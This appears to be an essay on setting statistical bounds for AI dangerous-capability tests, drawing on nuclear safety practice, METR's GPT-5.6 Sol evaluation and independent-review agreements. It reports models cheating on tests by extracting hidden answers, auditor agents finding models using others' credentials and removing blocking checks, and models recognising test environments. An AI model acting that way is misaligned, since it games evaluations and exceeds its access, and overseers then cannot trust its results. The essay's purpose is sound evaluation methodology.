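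OpenAI's study is a counterpart to validating a reactor code because it compares test results with what happened in use, although the matching was approximate and there were only six models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test helped to rank them. To set a bound, though, the evaluator needs to know the size of the gap between test results and real use, which differed widely between models. A company also can't collect the equivalent data for a dangerous capability without waiting for people to misuse the model.

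### Scoring choices

Even when a model tries its best, the evaluator has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

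| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon at 50 percent success | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting these attempts as successes instead of failures raises the estimate at least 24-fold. The two ends of the interval under METR's usual rule differ by a factor of 8, so the interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

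The same choice affects a test that allows no successes. Suppose that in 59 trials a model never breaks into a network by an approved route, but reaches the target three times by exploiting a flaw in the simulation. Counting those three trials as failures gives an upper limit of about 5 percent on its success rate. Discarding them gives 5.2 percent, and counting them as successes gives 12.6 percent.

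The right choice depends on whether the trick would work outside the test. A method that would also work on a real network is a success, because an attacker doesn't care whether the evaluator approved of it. Reading the answer from a file that exists only in the simulation doesn't show that the model can break into anything, but the trial also didn't test whether the model could have succeeded without the file.

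The evaluator can adapt the nuclear rules for crashed runs by repairing the flaw and repeating the trial on the same network, or by counting the trial as a success if no repair is possible. AI evaluators have more discretion than nuclear analysts, because cheating by a model isn't always as obvious as a code crash. An independent reviewer who doesn't know how many successes the company is allowed should settle the doubtful cases.

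### Users who adapt

An average over typical users doesn't describe someone who keeps changing tactics until one works. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to phrase a dangerous request, and one works half the time while the others never work. A user who picks a phrasing at random succeeds on average once in 2,000 attempts, which meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. But a user who finds the phrasing that works can keep using it and succeed half the time.

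The forecasts by Jones and colleagues concern the most effective query, which is closer to what matters here, but they cover only attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who studies each refusal and writes a new query in response breaks the assumption that later queries will resemble the test queries.

Repeated attempts can help a model more when it gets feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The extra submissions raised their score by 9.3 points when the models were told only that their answer had been saved, and by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right. Someone breaking into a network usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, while a novice in a laboratory may wait days for an unclear result.

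OpenAI does something similar to the reactor analysts' search for the worst pipe break. It gives auditor agents (AI models that look for misbehaviour in other models) a large amount of computing power, and the agents change the task after seeing how the tested model responds. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress.

But a break can occur in only a limited number of places, whereas the attacks someone might try are unlimited. An unsuccessful search also has no confidence level, because the attempts aren't random draws.

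The evaluator can get a statistical claim by treating a whole search as one trial. If 59 teams each spend a month attacking the model and all fail, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that at most about 5 percent of similar teams would succeed. That would be very expensive, and the teams would have to be independent. If they all learned the same techniques from the same forum, they would count as fewer than 59 independent trials, like attempts at related tasks.

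### Changes after the test

An AI developer can keep a model's weights fixed during a test, much as the CSAU team froze its code. But the developer may later give the model new tools or instructions, or adjust the filters that screen requests. Any of these changes could make the measured success rate out of date.

An unchanged model can also become more dangerous. AISI points out that as tokens become cheaper, more people can afford large budgets. An amateur may later be able to afford an attempt that only a wealthy group could pay for at the time of the test, so the company should retest when prices fall far enough.

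The US rule on cooling analyses, which counts changes in either direction towards its 50 °F threshold, suggests how to handle small changes. An AI company could keep a set of 100 easier tasks, such as the separate steps of an intrusion, and rerun them after each update. Suppose the company sets its threshold at a change of 5 tasks, and the model completes 20 before an update and 31 after it. The company would then have to repeat the full test.

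A drop should also count, because the model may have learned to recognise the tasks rather than become weaker. OpenAI warns that a new generation of models may easily identify a test environment that seemed realistic to the previous one, and that evidence about one generation may not be enough for the next.

The EU Code's shortcut for models that resemble an accepted one is a partial counterpart, but it sets no numerical threshold.

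### Selective reporting and independent review

Evaluators choose the tasks, budget, scaffold and scoring rule, and may try several versions of each. A company that reports only the most favourable combination raises the risk of a false pass, just as repeating a test until the model passes would. METR avoided this with GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing its results under all three scoring rules.

Someone outside the company has to inspect the full record to detect this kind of selection. NRC reviewers have legal authority over the companies whose methods they examine, whereas outside assessors of AI models mostly depend on agreements with the developer.

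METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and didn't change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

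Assessors gained more access later in the year. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

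The post welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The agreements also focus at first on alignment and safeguards, not on counting trials of dangerous capabilities. Still, assessors can get training data, evaluation data and source code, so a future agreement could also cover the complete log of capability tests.

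Dated corrections also help. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to explain which alignment evaluations it had built after training, and to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Readers can see from the change log that the original lacked this explanation.

### Stating an imperfect bound

Even with so many doubtful assumptions, a company has a reason to calculate a bound. As with guesses about exposure, critics can dispute an assumption more easily once the company has written it down.

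After rejecting all three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it judged that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR gave its reasons, so readers can dispute them, but it gave no figure for how wrong the judgement might be.

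A claim is easier to refute when it states a bound. Suppose a company claims, at 95 percent confidence, that at most 5 percent of attempts at a task succeed with 20 million tokens per attempt. If an outsider repeats the test 59 times and the model succeeds ten times, the claim is almost certainly wrong. If the model succeeds ten times only when given 100 million tokens per attempt, the company's elicitation was too weak for the attackers it had in mind.

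People may repeat the 5 percent and forget the conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is only a claim about a test configuration. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that recognise tests, and proposes an audit that produces a restricted claim instead of a capability score.

The invented company might make this restricted claim: "Version 3 failed all 59 trials on networks drawn from this collection, with 20 million tokens per trial and these tools. We don't know whether it recognised the trials as tests." This is less reassuring than "at most 5 percent", but an outsider would know which test to repeat and what to change.
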